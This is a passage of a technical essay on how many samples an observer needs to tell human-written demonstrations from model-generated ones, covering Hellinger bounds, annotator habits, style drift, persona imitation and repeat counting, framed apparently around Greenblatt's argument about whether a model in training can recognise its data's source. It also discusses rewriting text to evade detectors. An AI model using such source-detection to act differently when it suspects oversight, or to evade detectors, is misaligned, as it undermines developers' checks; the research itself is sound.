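The rates in the middle row are the collapse rates of the person and the better block-stacking robot. In the last row, a single occurrence proves the source is the model, so the observer only needs a batch large enough to contain one. A developer who measured only single-episode accuracy would rate the three phrases as equally hard to exploit, although one of them reveals the source 25 times faster than another. For a TV of δ, 1/d_H² is at most 2/δ², which is 800 here, so the common phrase is close to the hardest possible case for the observer.

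Higher accuracy takes more episodes, but not many more. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) describes the known result that, when human and model are equally likely beforehand, the number of episodes needed is proportional to log(1/error)/d_H². In the phrase example, going from 1,000 to 3,000 episodes cuts the error from about 6% to 0.3%.

Their new result is a formula for unequal prior odds, where the Hellinger distance alone doesn't determine how many episodes are needed. Suppose that a model wrote one batch in 100. An observer who always answers "human" is wrong 1% of the time and wants to reduce this to 0.1%. If the model uses some phrase in 5% of its episodes and people never use it, 45 episodes per batch are enough. Any occurrence proves that the model wrote the batch, so the only errors are model batches that happen to lack the phrase.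 If instead people use the phrase in 5% of their episodes and the model never does, the Hellinger distance is the same, but the observer needs 135 episodes. The observer now has to infer the model from the phrase's absence, and human batches are so common that even a small share of them without the phrase would cause too many false alarms. When a source is rare, features it adds are therefore much more useful evidence than features it omits. If the observer requires a very small error, however, the prior odds hardly affect the number of episodes needed, and the simple rule applies again.

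The observer does not have to choose the batch size in advance. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) presents a method for testing texts one at a time. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each text's detector score, on terms that are fair if the source is human. Fair bets have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so a tester who declares the source a model when the stake reaches 20 will wrongly accuse at most 5% of human sources. The method adjusts the bets as it goes so that the stake grows quickly when the source is a model. It needs a detector whose average score differs between human and model text, though the difference can be small.

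### Whether better models escape detection

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to fail as models improve because they assumed that more advanced models come closer to a fixed distribution of human text, as measured by total variation (TV) distance. Besides their estimates for GPT-2, they tested this assumption on an artificial language in which each symbol depended only on the one before. They trained small neural networks on 20,000 sequences of three symbols, short enough to calculate TV exactly. The distance fell as the networks grew. Their conclusion applies to a detector that must decide from a single text whether a human or a model wrote it.

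Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the published version of *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an observer can often collect more samples. Their example is a Twitter account that might be a bot. With a TV of 0.1, the AUROC for one post cannot exceed about 0.6, which looks hopeless, but an account has many posts. They give the number of samples needed for an AUROC of A as at least of the order of

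(1/δ²)·log(1/(1 − A)),

where δ is the TV for one sample. The result assumes that all the samples share a source and that δ is above zero. It also assumes the best possible detector, which knows h and m exactly, and nobody has such a detector for real text. The basic version treats the samples as independent. An extension allows groups of dependent samples and adds terms that increase the count.

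The formula is best understood as a number of samples that is enough for any pair of sources with that TV, though a particular pair may need far fewer. For the phrase that people never use, 1/δ² is 400 episodes, but 40 already give 94% accuracy.

The two groups disagree about how fast δ shrinks compared with how many samples the observer can collect. If a better model reduced the phrase's frequency from 55% to 50.5%, leaving a tenth of the original difference, the observer would need about 100 times as many episodes, or 80,000 by the 1/d_H² rule. If models keep improving, a batch of any fixed size eventually becomes uninformative, but an observer who keeps collecting episodes can eventually detect any difference that stays fixed. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a model will ever match human text exactly, because people are so varied.

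Their direct test of two samples against one has a puzzling result. They took passages from news articles and Wikipedia, had GPT-2 write counterparts, and trained a simple classifier on word counts. Its AUROC was 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two from the same source. This is more than independent evidence should add. If a detector's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for both sources, adding its scores over n texts changes an AUROC of A to

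Φ(√n·Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two texts and an A of 0.73, this gives 0.81. Even without the assumption about bell curves, a pair of sources whose best possible AUROC was 0.73 for one text could not exceed 0.96 for two. The classifier for single texts must therefore have missed evidence that the separately trained classifier for pairs picked up, and the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the second text.

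Model text also doesn't have to differ from human text everywhere. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) found that all four of its datasets had some sentences that appear in both human and model texts, though the shares were generally small. If a share α of a model's sentences effectively comes from the human distribution, the paper's version of the formula replaces 1/δ² with 1/((1 − α)²δ²).

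If half of the model's episodes contained the stock phrase at the human rate, its overall frequency would drop from 55% to 52.5%, and the observer would need about 4,000 episodes instead of 1,000 for 94% accuracy. This dilution gives less protection when the model uses a phrase that people never use. Halving the rate of such a phrase from 5% to 2.5% only doubles the number of episodes needed, from 40 to 80.

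### Observers with limited computing power

All these bounds describe an ideal observer who can calculate any probability. A trained detector or a model in training has limited computing power, and cryptographers study what such observers can do.

Their main tool is the hybrid argument, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1984. It is the replacement argument from the first section, used here to bound what a batch can reveal. If no observer of a given size has an advantage above δ on one episode, then no observer of about that size has an advantage above kδ on k independent episodes. An observer that exceeded kδ could detect at least one of the k replacements with an advantage above δ. It could then classify a single unknown episode by putting it in that replacement's position and filling the other positions with episodes of known source.

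For a δ of 0.05, the hybrid bound allows near-certainty after 20 episodes. The common phrase takes 1,000 episodes to reach 94%, so the bound is far too loose in that case. Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin later tightened the bound to roughly 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. The phrase that people never use reaches this limit exactly, so nobody can guarantee a better bound from the single-episode advantage alone.

The hybrid argument works only if the observer can fill the other positions. In *Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich and Sudan use this limitation to build sources that an efficient program can tell apart with k + 1 samples but not with k. In the simplest case, k = 1, one source produces points (x, ax + b) on a secret line, with x chosen at random, b taken from the lower half of the possible values, and the arithmetic done in a finite number system. The other source produces random pairs of numbers.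 A single point on an unknown line looks like a random pair. Two points determine the line, so an observer can work out b and check whether it falls in the lower half. Random pairs pass this check only half the time. For larger k, the line becomes a polynomial of degree k, which takes k + 1 points to determine.

This works only because the observer cannot produce points on the secret line. An observer who could would generate one, pair it with the unknown point, and run the two-point check. So an efficient program that could sample from both sources would need only one unknown sample to tell them apart. Labelled examples would also break the construction, because an observer with k + 1 points known to come from the polynomial can work out the whole polynomial and test each later point individually.

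A model in training sees human episodes and can generate its own for comparison, so the source of a corpus is unlikely to stay hidden from it.

Marcussen and colleagues work out how many samples an observer of limited size needs to tell two sources apart. They use a pseudo-Hellinger distance, which is the Hellinger distance between two stand-ins, one for each source. The observer can tell each stand-in from its original with at most a tiny advantage ε, and the stand-ins are chosen to be as close to each other as possible. In Christiano's example of cat photographs with hidden messages, a stand-in could have random noise in place of the messages. A judge who can't detect the messages couldn't tell this stand-in from the original, so only the remaining differences would affect the distance.

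If the pseudo-Hellinger distance is δ, such an observer's advantage on k episodes is at most √(2kδ²) + 2kε. A larger observer can achieve an advantage of at least 1 − exp(−kδ²) − 2kε. These are the earlier bounds with a small correction, and they again imply that about 1/δ² episodes are needed. The larger observer may be enormous, because the guarantee allows its size to grow with k/ε⁶, which includes a factor of a trillion when ε is 0.01. The theorem therefore gives a precise estimate of the number of episodes but little indication of how much computing power a real detector would need, which only experiments can show.

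### Detectors with several documents

Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's score over N documents of their rewritten text, which had evaded every detector when they tested one document at a time. For each N, they reported the result of the best of nine detectors. Because false accusations are harmful, they measured the area under the ROC curve only where the false positive rate is 1% or less.

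The rewritten Reddit comments stayed hard to detect in samples of up to about 50 documents, while comments by a model trained only to evade FastDetectGPT became detectable with 5. The rewriting also worked well on Amazon reviews, but rewritten blog posts were detectable with just 5 documents. The researchers attribute this to their training data, which consisted of informal Reddit comments from which the model could learn little about more formal writing.

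Averaging a detector's scores works like adding log-likelihood ratios, except that the score is a rougher guide to the source. The gap still grows with √N as long as the average score differs between the two sources. A better score would require fewer documents, so the figure of 50 depends on the detectors as well as the text. If the detectors had been ideal, 50 documents would correspond to a d_H² of around 0.02 per document, but the true distance may be larger. The contrast with blog posts is also a warning to developers that an imitator that is hard to detect on one kind of task can be detectable within a handful of episodes on another.

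Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that decisions about a source should rest on several documents. They point out that the people who need such decisions often already have those documents, since teachers keep earlier essays, conference organisers can pool a reviewer's reports, and online platforms store whole posting histories. Companies that buy demonstrations can similarly group episodes by source if they record which annotator or supplier delivered each one.

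### Dataset inference

Membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data, is a parallel case. It barely works on single texts for large language models. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether a model had trained on a whole set of texts, such as an author's books.

Their method needs two sets of texts from the same distribution: a suspect set, which the model may have trained on, and a private set, such as unpublished drafts, which it cannot have seen. The researchers computed 52 membership scores for each text, most of them based on how well the model predicts it. They used part of each set to learn which scores were informative, combined those into a single score, and tested whether its average differed between the remaining texts of the two sets.

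They tried this on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of texts called the Pile, with some texts held out. With 1,000 texts, the test correctly identified the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile they examined, at a significance threshold of 0.1. Many of the p-values (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. When they compared two held-out sets of 500 texts each, the test gave no false positives.

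*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) measured how the signal grows with the amount of text. The table gives the paper's AUROC figures for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The last row is a prediction from the √n formula above, assuming that the 500 documents are independent and that each is as informative as one paragraph.

| Amount of text | arXiv papers | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
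|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |
| Predicted for 500 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The prediction fits surprisingly well, although the Hacker News result varied widely between runs. Most arXiv papers contain several paragraphs, so the figure would have been even higher if those paragraphs were fully independent. Adding up scores failed where single paragraphs carried no signal. For GitHub code, the AUROC was about 0.49 for a paragraph and 0.50 for 500 documents. Puerto and colleagues put the threshold for useful aggregation at a paragraph AUROC of about 0.51.

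Fine-tuning made the signal much stronger. A smaller Pythia model trained further on Wikipedia articles gave an AUROC of 0.577 for a paragraph and 0.997 for 500 documents. A model fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning gave 0.79 for a single question and 0.99 for a group of 20. Demonstrations are also fine-tuning data, so they probably leave much clearer traces in a model than the same amount of ordinary pretraining text.

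A group test also adds up differences that have nothing to do with the question. Maini and colleagues showed this with a well-known membership test that had scored an AUROC of about 0.7 on Wikipedia articles, where those from the training data dated from before 2023 and the others were newer. When they replaced the older articles with ones the model had never trained on, the score was still 0.7. The test was responding to differences between older and newer articles, and its score fell to about 0.5 when both sets came from the same period. Similarly, someone who compares last year's human demonstrations with this year's model demonstrations may find an overwhelming difference that would have appeared even if people had written both.

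### How closely a batch has to match

Developers can also use the Hellinger bound to set a target. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 episodes, and the developer wants even an ideal observer to be right no more than 52.5% of the time about whether people wrote them. The upper bound guarantees this if d_H² is at most 0.05²/(2 × 10,000), or 0.000000125. If the only difference were a phrase that people use in 50% of episodes, the model would have to use it in no more than 50.05%. Confirming this match would take several million episodes from each source, and a real corpus has thousands of features that could differ.

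A more practical defence is to limit how many episodes an observer can tell came from the same source. If every batch had only 20 episodes and nothing linked one batch to another, an ideal observer using the phrase that appears in 50% of one source's episodes and 55% of the other's would identify a batch's source about 59% of the time. Removing account names and shuffling the episodes makes the groups smaller still, provided that the observer can't regroup the episodes by topic or style.

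For Greenblatt's argument, the relevant group is the set of episodes the model can connect when it acts. A model that starts each task with an empty context can judge only the current episode. If the context also holds a long record of earlier work by the same source, the model can examine all of those episodes together. Testing it on single episodes would then understate how well it can tell human from model demonstrations, so the developer should test it on contexts as long as those it will have in use.

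## Variation between demonstrators and drift over time

The rates in the previous section hold for independent episodes, but each person's habits make their episodes depend on one another. This dependence can reveal whether a corpus came from people or a model, even when each model episode on its own is indistinguishable from a human one.

### Identical episodes, different corpora

Suppose the developer recruits 20 annotators at random from a population in which half the people use bullet points in 10% of their answers and the other half use them in 90%. Each annotator writes 50 answers. A model uses bullet points in 50% of its answers, independently from one answer to the next. The human and model answers are otherwise alike.

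A randomly chosen human answer has bullet points with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5, the same as the model's. The marginal distributions are identical, so the single-episode total variation distance is zero and nobody can distinguish human from model better than chance from one answer.

Two answers by the same annotator match in whether they have bullet points with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, whether that annotator uses bullet points in 10% of answers or 90%. Two answers by the model match with probability 0.5. An observer who guesses "human" when the two answers match and "model" otherwise is right 66% of the time, and accuracy rises quickly with more answers from the same annotator.

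| Answers known to share an author | Best accuracy at equal odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

The number of bulleted answers in an annotator's batch of 50 has a variance of

50 × 0.09 + 50² × 0.16 = 4.5 + 400 = 404.5.

The first term comes from the random scatter in one person's answers, which has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per answer. The second comes from differences between people, whose rates all lie 0.4 from the average of 0.5, giving a variance of 0.4² = 0.16. The model has only random scatter, so the variance of its count over 50 answers is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. Most human batches contain around 5 or around 45 bulleted answers, while most model batches contain around 25.

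Statisticians call this excess overdispersion: the counts vary more than they would if episodes were independent and had the same average rate. Here the variance is 32.4 times as large. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance of single episodes that lies between demonstrators, which is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 in this example. It is also the correlation between two answers by the same annotator. For batches of n episodes, the two measures are related by

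overdispersion factor = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Because the factor grows with n, weak habits matter in large batches. If half the annotators used bullet points 45% of the time and the other half 55%, ρ would be only 0.01 and two answers by one person would agree 50.5% of the time. The variance would still be 1.5 times the model's for batches of 50 and 6 times for batches of 500.

Removing the annotators' names and shuffling the 1,000 answers hides the batches, but the total number of bulleted answers still varies more for people than for the model, because 20 annotators are a small sample. The variance for people is 20 × 404.5 = 8,090, which gives a standard deviation of about 90, compared with 16 for the model. A random draw contains exactly ten light and ten heavy users of bullet points only 18% of the time, and replacing one light user with a heavy user raises the expected total by 40. An observer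 who answers "model" when the total is between 470 and 530 is right about 86% of the time.

That rule depends on knowing in advance that both sources average 50%, and on recruiting annotators at random. If the developer deliberately hired ten of each kind, the human total would have a standard deviation of only 9.5, less than the model's. If 1,000 randomly recruited annotators wrote one answer each, the episodes would be independent and the human total would vary as much as the model's.

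The example is a special case of a general relation. Let hₐ(x) be the probability that annotator a produces episode x, and P(a) the probability of recruiting that annotator. A batch by one person has the joint distribution

Σₐ P(a) · hₐ(x₁) · hₐ(x₂) ⋯ hₐ(xₙ).

A model that matches the average person exactly has the distribution m(x) = Σₐ P(a)·hₐ(x), where P(a) is the probability of choosing annotator a and hₐ is that annotator's distribution over episodes. If the model's episodes are independent, their joint distribution is m(x₁) · m(x₂) ⋯ m(xₙ). This matches the joint distribution of n episodes from one randomly chosen annotator when n = 1, but differs for larger n unless all the annotators write alike. Fine-tuning on a pooled corpus without annotator names trains the model toward m, so even a perfectly trained model would have the wrong joint distribution if it answered every prompt in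 a fresh context. When several answers share a context, they need not be independent, because the earlier answers may influence the style of later ones.

### How recognisable annotators are

Real habits are less extreme than this, but they are strong enough for classifiers to recognise individual annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise each dataset's five most productive annotators from a single example. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often the classifier is right when it names an annotator with the share of that annotator's examples it finds. In CommonsenseQA, which has about 11,000 questions by 132 people, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five. In MNLI,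 which has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, it was below 0.5. The classifier saw whole examples, so it may have used subject matter as well as style.

Annotators in the same datasets share the work unevenly. Five of CommonsenseQA's 132 annotators wrote about 70% of it. The variance that personal habits add to a corpus total is proportional to the sum of the annotators' squared shares, so the habits of these 132 people average out no better than those of about ten equally busy people would. A developer who judges by the number of annotators will therefore overestimate how well a corpus represents the population.

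Models also learn these habits. Geva and colleagues tested models on OpenBookQA questions by annotators who had written none of the training examples. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size, although the losses in the other two datasets were smaller and less consistent. To check whether some annotators had just written harder questions, the researchers moved a small part of a held-out annotator's work into the training set. For the top five annotators in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had needed examples of their writing.

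In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify annotators without using subject matter as a clue. In their main dataset, four annotators judged the same pairs of sentences and explained each judgment. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most words like "might" and "could". The researchers converted each judgment and explanation into a list of numbers and subtracted the part that reflected the sentence pair. From one annotation, a classifier identified the right annotator about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96% when it used the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

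Annotators' personal tendencies show even when they only assign labels. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave models a learned representation of each annotator or of that annotator's past labels, which improved predictions of individual labels on six of eight datasets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, treated each of 47 annotators as a separate source of data. Their method reached an F1 of 78.0 in finding names in news text, compared with 74.4 when the annotators' work was pooled.

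Robot demonstrations can be used to estimate an intraclass correlation. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected demonstrations from people who steered simulated robot arms with smartphones. One experienced operator supplied 200 episodes per task for most tasks. Six other operators, whom the researchers had divided into better, adequate and inexperienced pairs, supplied 50 each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of time steps per episode. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of the variance in the six operators' data that lies between the pairs.

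| Task | One operator | Better pair | Adequate pair | Inexperienced pair | Share between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 48 ± 6 | 72 ± 24 | 94 ± 30 | 145 ± 40 | 0.48 |
| Move a can | 116 ± 14 | 143 ± 29 | 181 ± 47 | 304 ± 148 | 0.36 |
| Fit a square nut | 151 ± 20 | 185 ± 46 | 265 ± 78 | 357 ± 150 | 0.33 |

The intraclass correlation between individual operators must be at least as high as the values in the last column, because the two operators in a pair may also differ from each other. The researchers chose operators of unequal skill, so a typical workforce might vary less. But even a ρ of 0.33 would make the variance of a 50-episode total 17 times what it would be if the episodes were independent.

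The machine-generated episodes in this study all last 150 steps because the researchers ran the robot for a fixed time, so an observer could separate them from human episodes by length alone. The machine episodes also came from checkpoints saved throughout training, 5 for the cube task and 13 for the can. Most of the checkpoints never succeeded, while the last few succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. Success is therefore overdispersed in the machine corpus too. Overdispersion shows that the episodes came from several sources or that the source changed, but it doesn't prove that people produced them.

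An imitator may be able to use the dependence between steps in an episode. On the nut task, giving the imitator a memory of earlier steps raised its success rate from 79% to 84% with one person's demonstrations, but from 53% to 78% with six people's. One possible reason for the larger gain is that memory lets the imitator work out from the early movements whose manner to continue, although the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation.

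### Recovering the groups without names

Removing names protects a corpus only if an observer cannot reconstruct the groups from the text. An observer cannot do this in the bullet-point example, where each answer has only one yes-or-no feature, but real episodes have many more features.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify an author from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depends heavily on familiarity with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it.

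Most annotators are not well-known writers, so a model is unlikely to be able to name them at first. But a model that trains on thousands of episodes by the same person may learn that person's style and could then link the episodes without knowing a name. Desai and colleagues did not test this. Linking also becomes easier once an observer has a few texts known to be by the same person. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an experiment by Bao and Carpuat in which a system's top eight guesses included the right Reddit author 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16.

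A person often has more than one style. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled each of 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia pages as a mixture of styles. One style fitted best for 21% of them, two to four for 61%, and five or more for the rest. An observer who sorts anonymous episodes by style might therefore split one annotator into several. The resulting groups would still show more agreement than independent episodes, so miscounting the annotators wouldn't necessarily stop the observer from identifying the source.

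### Style drift

Style drift is a change in how episodes are written over time or from one demonstrator to the next. Like personal habits, it creates dependence between episodes, but here the similar episodes are close in time. Human style drifts because annotators join and leave, get tired, learn the task and receive new guidelines. A fixed model given similar prompts under the same settings produces episodes from the same distribution until someone replaces it.

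Suppose all the annotators use bullet points in 30% of their answers during the first half of a project. The developer then revises the guidelines, and the rate rises to 70% in the second half. Over the whole project the rate is 50%, the same as the model's. With 500 answers in each half, the number of bulleted answers has a standard deviation of 14.5, close to the model's 16, so a shuffled corpus without dates provides very little evidence of which source produced it. With dates, the observer sees about 150 bulleted answers in the first half and 350 in the second. The difference of 200 is more than twelve times the standard deviation of the same difference for the model. Deleting the annotators' names would not help, because the observer needs only the dates to see the change.

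Some drift happens within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 small photographs in order. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some annotators' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got sharply worse. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered, yet still passed the checks meant to catch inattentive workers.

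In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students as they labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 60 in the seventh. The median time between labels also fell, from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 by the sixth batch.

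The cause of the decline is less clear. The average run of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students were working on autopilot. But independent labels in the corpus's overall proportions would give runs of about 1.6, so a change in the mix of tweets could explain part of the increase. Labelling speed did not predict agreement. The best predictor was the time between the students' labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when more than a day separated them. The later batches were spread over more days, apparently because of university deadlines. Changes in the students' judgment over time would make agreement fall as the gap grew, but so would occasional discussion of tweets they labelled at the same time, even though they could not see each other's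 labels.

Turnover among demonstrators can change a corpus even if each person's behavior stays the same. While building a dataset of paraphrases from news interviews, *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) found that people recruited later were slower and passed fewer quality checks. The paper could not explain why, and switched to recruiting everyone at once.

Writers also change over longer periods. Yadav and colleagues fitted a model to each writer's first 50 documents and tested it on later ones. Recognition worsened over time, falling sharply within 24 months, especially on Reddit and mailing lists. Models fitted to later windows worked about as well in those windows as the first models had in theirs. The number of styles per writer also stayed about the same, so the writers had changed styles without becoming less consistent.

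*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), by contrast, found that the accuracy of crowd workers who had completed more than 100 tasks changed very little over their time on the job, and that their phrasing became only slightly more repetitive. Both results are plausible, because these workers repeated the same kind of short task, while the writers in Yadav and colleagues' study wrote freely. A developer shouldn't assume that every annotator drifts. Turnover and revised instructions may change a corpus more than gradual changes in individuals do.

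Human writing can also drift because annotators adopt new tools. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much writing complexity varied among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. Having language models polish human texts from before the release reduced the variance by 21% to 50%. The researchers did not group texts by author, so they did not measure intraclass correlation, but if annotators all polish their answers with the same model, their personal habits will probably become less distinct and the human corpus will look more like one from a single source.

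A sudden change in style could mean that a supplier has switched from people to a model, but new guidelines or an update to a model already in use can also change all the answers on the same day. Changes that affect annotators at different times are stronger evidence of separate people, for example when one tires late in each session and another improves over the first week. Comparing corpora from different dates also has the same problem that Maini and colleagues found with older and newer Wikipedia articles.

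### Whether one model can imitate many people

A model doesn't have to write independent episodes. A developer could write descriptions of 20 imaginary annotators, or personas, and have the model keep to one persona for each batch of 50 episodes. If the instructions made half the personas use bullet points 10% of the time and half 90%, and the model followed them exactly, the corpus would have the same joint distribution as the human one. The objection is therefore right in principle, but in practice the personas have to reproduce every habit that an observer might check, with the right variation both between people and within each person's work.

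Persona prompting captures part of this variation. In tests on four surveys, *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given relevant persona attributes predicted answers better on questions where people disagreed widely than on questions where they mostly agreed. Without personas the pattern was reversed, so the attributes evidently gave the models some information about how people differ.

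Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared models with 14,000 individual respondents to a European survey. They described each respondent to a model through attributes such as country and personal values, and had it answer 15 attitude questions as that person. They then measured how much of the variation in answers the attributes accounted for, relative to the variance of the human answers.

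| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the attributes | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Effective dimensions of the answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The second row measures how many independent patterns of variation the 15 answers contain. The personas differ from one another, but too predictably and in too few ways. Two people with the same country, values and other attributes often disagree, while two runs of the same persona mostly agree. Repeating a prompt added only 12% as much variation as the attributes leave unexplained in people. In the bullet-point example, real nurses include both light and heavy users of bullet points, but a model asked to write as a nurse may give every nurse the same habit. Writing more personas wouldn't remove this problem if the model filled in the unstated details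 the same way each time.

These were survey answers, and demonstrations leave more room for style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that language models still struggled to imitate the style of everyday authors, though giving them samples of an author's writing consistently helped. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which are now well behind the best available.

Fine-tuning on a particular person's work has been more successful. Besides identifying annotators, Chen and colleagues tried to imitate them with two small models. They prompted a model with a written profile of the annotator, prompted it with the profile and 50 examples, or fine-tuned a separate copy on each annotator's work. A classifier trained on groups of human annotations then judged groups of the output. The table gives the average probability it assigned to the intended annotator. Guessing among the four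 annotators would give 0.25.

| Task and model | Profile | Profile and 50 examples | Fine-tuning per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Paraphrases, Qwen3 4B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrases, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Prompting with examples worked well on the paraphrases but poorly on the sentence pairs, while fine-tuning worked on both. Larger models narrowed the gap on several measures but did not close it everywhere. A single fine-tuned model given only an annotator's number made the four annotators much less distinct than separate copies did. The objection faces a practical obstacle because the method that worked best needs hundreds of real annotations from each person it imitates.

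The classifier had to choose among four people and could not answer "not a person". A high score means that the output resembled the intended annotator more than the other three, but it could still differ from all four in ways that reveal a model produced it. To settle the objection, an experimenter would have to test whether a detector can separate whole batches by people from whole batches by their imitations. The imitations would also need to vary over time, with simulated annotators who arrive late, tire during a session and adapt to new guidelines. A developer could script all of this, but only after measuring how it happens in a real workforce.

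## Repetition and topic mix in a corpus

Personal habits and drift make human episodes resemble one another. Model episodes can also resemble one another, because a model may keep making the same few choices. An observer can detect this repetition by counting repeated choices, without knowing in advance which ones will recur.

### Counting repeats

Suppose people who write short stories draw on 10,000 equally likely plots, while a model draws on only 500 of them, also equally likely. An observer knows both totals but doesn't know which 500 plots the model uses. The observer then can't use a single story to tell whether a person or the model wrote it, because every plot is equally likely to be among the 500.

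A batch of n stories contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a source has N equally likely plots, each pair shares a plot with probability 1/N, so the expected number of matching pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2N).

A hundred stories contain 4,950 pairs, which gives about 0.5 matches for people and 9.9 for the model.

| Stories in the batch | Expected matches, people | Expected matches, model | Best accuracy at equal odds |
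|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 71% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 99% |

With 50 stories, the best rule is to answer "model" if any plot occurs twice. This is a birthday test, named after the fact that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of stories, so evidence accumulates quickly as the batch grows. The required batch size is proportional to the square root of the number of plots. If people had 10 million plots and the model 500,000, the observer would need about 1,600 stories for 90% accuracy instead of 50.

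An observer with a list of the model's 500 plots could identify the source of a single story 97.5% of the time by checking the list, since 95% of human stories have a plot that is not on it. This matters for Greenblatt's argument because the model in training has something close to such a list, in the probabilities it gives to the stories it reads. The model may therefore be able to detect repetition from one episode, while an outsider would need a batch.

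Some real plots are more popular than others. If 5% of human stories used the same plot, that plot alone would produce about 12 matching pairs in 100 stories, more than the model's 9.9. A count of repeats therefore means little unless it can be compared with the count from a similar batch known to be human.

### Judges that see several samples

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday test on image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a judge that is trained to tell its images from real ones, much like Arthur and Eva in Christiano's game. They drew a batch of generated images, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looked through these for duplicates. If batches of size s contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator can produce at most roughly s² different images.

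For two GANs trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 images was enough to find duplicates, which suggests the GANs could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces. The training set had over 200,000 images. A third method needed batches of 1,000, implying about a million faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised their data. Arora and Zhang acknowledge that a generator that produced one image 10% of the time would fail the test even if the rest of its output never repeated, though they would count that as a failure too.

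They also varied the size of the judge. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the judge's size, then levelled off. This fits an earlier theoretical result that a judge of limited size can be nearly unable to tell real images from a fairly small collection of generated ones. The test was crude, but it suggests that the judge's capacity may limit how much variety a generator learns.

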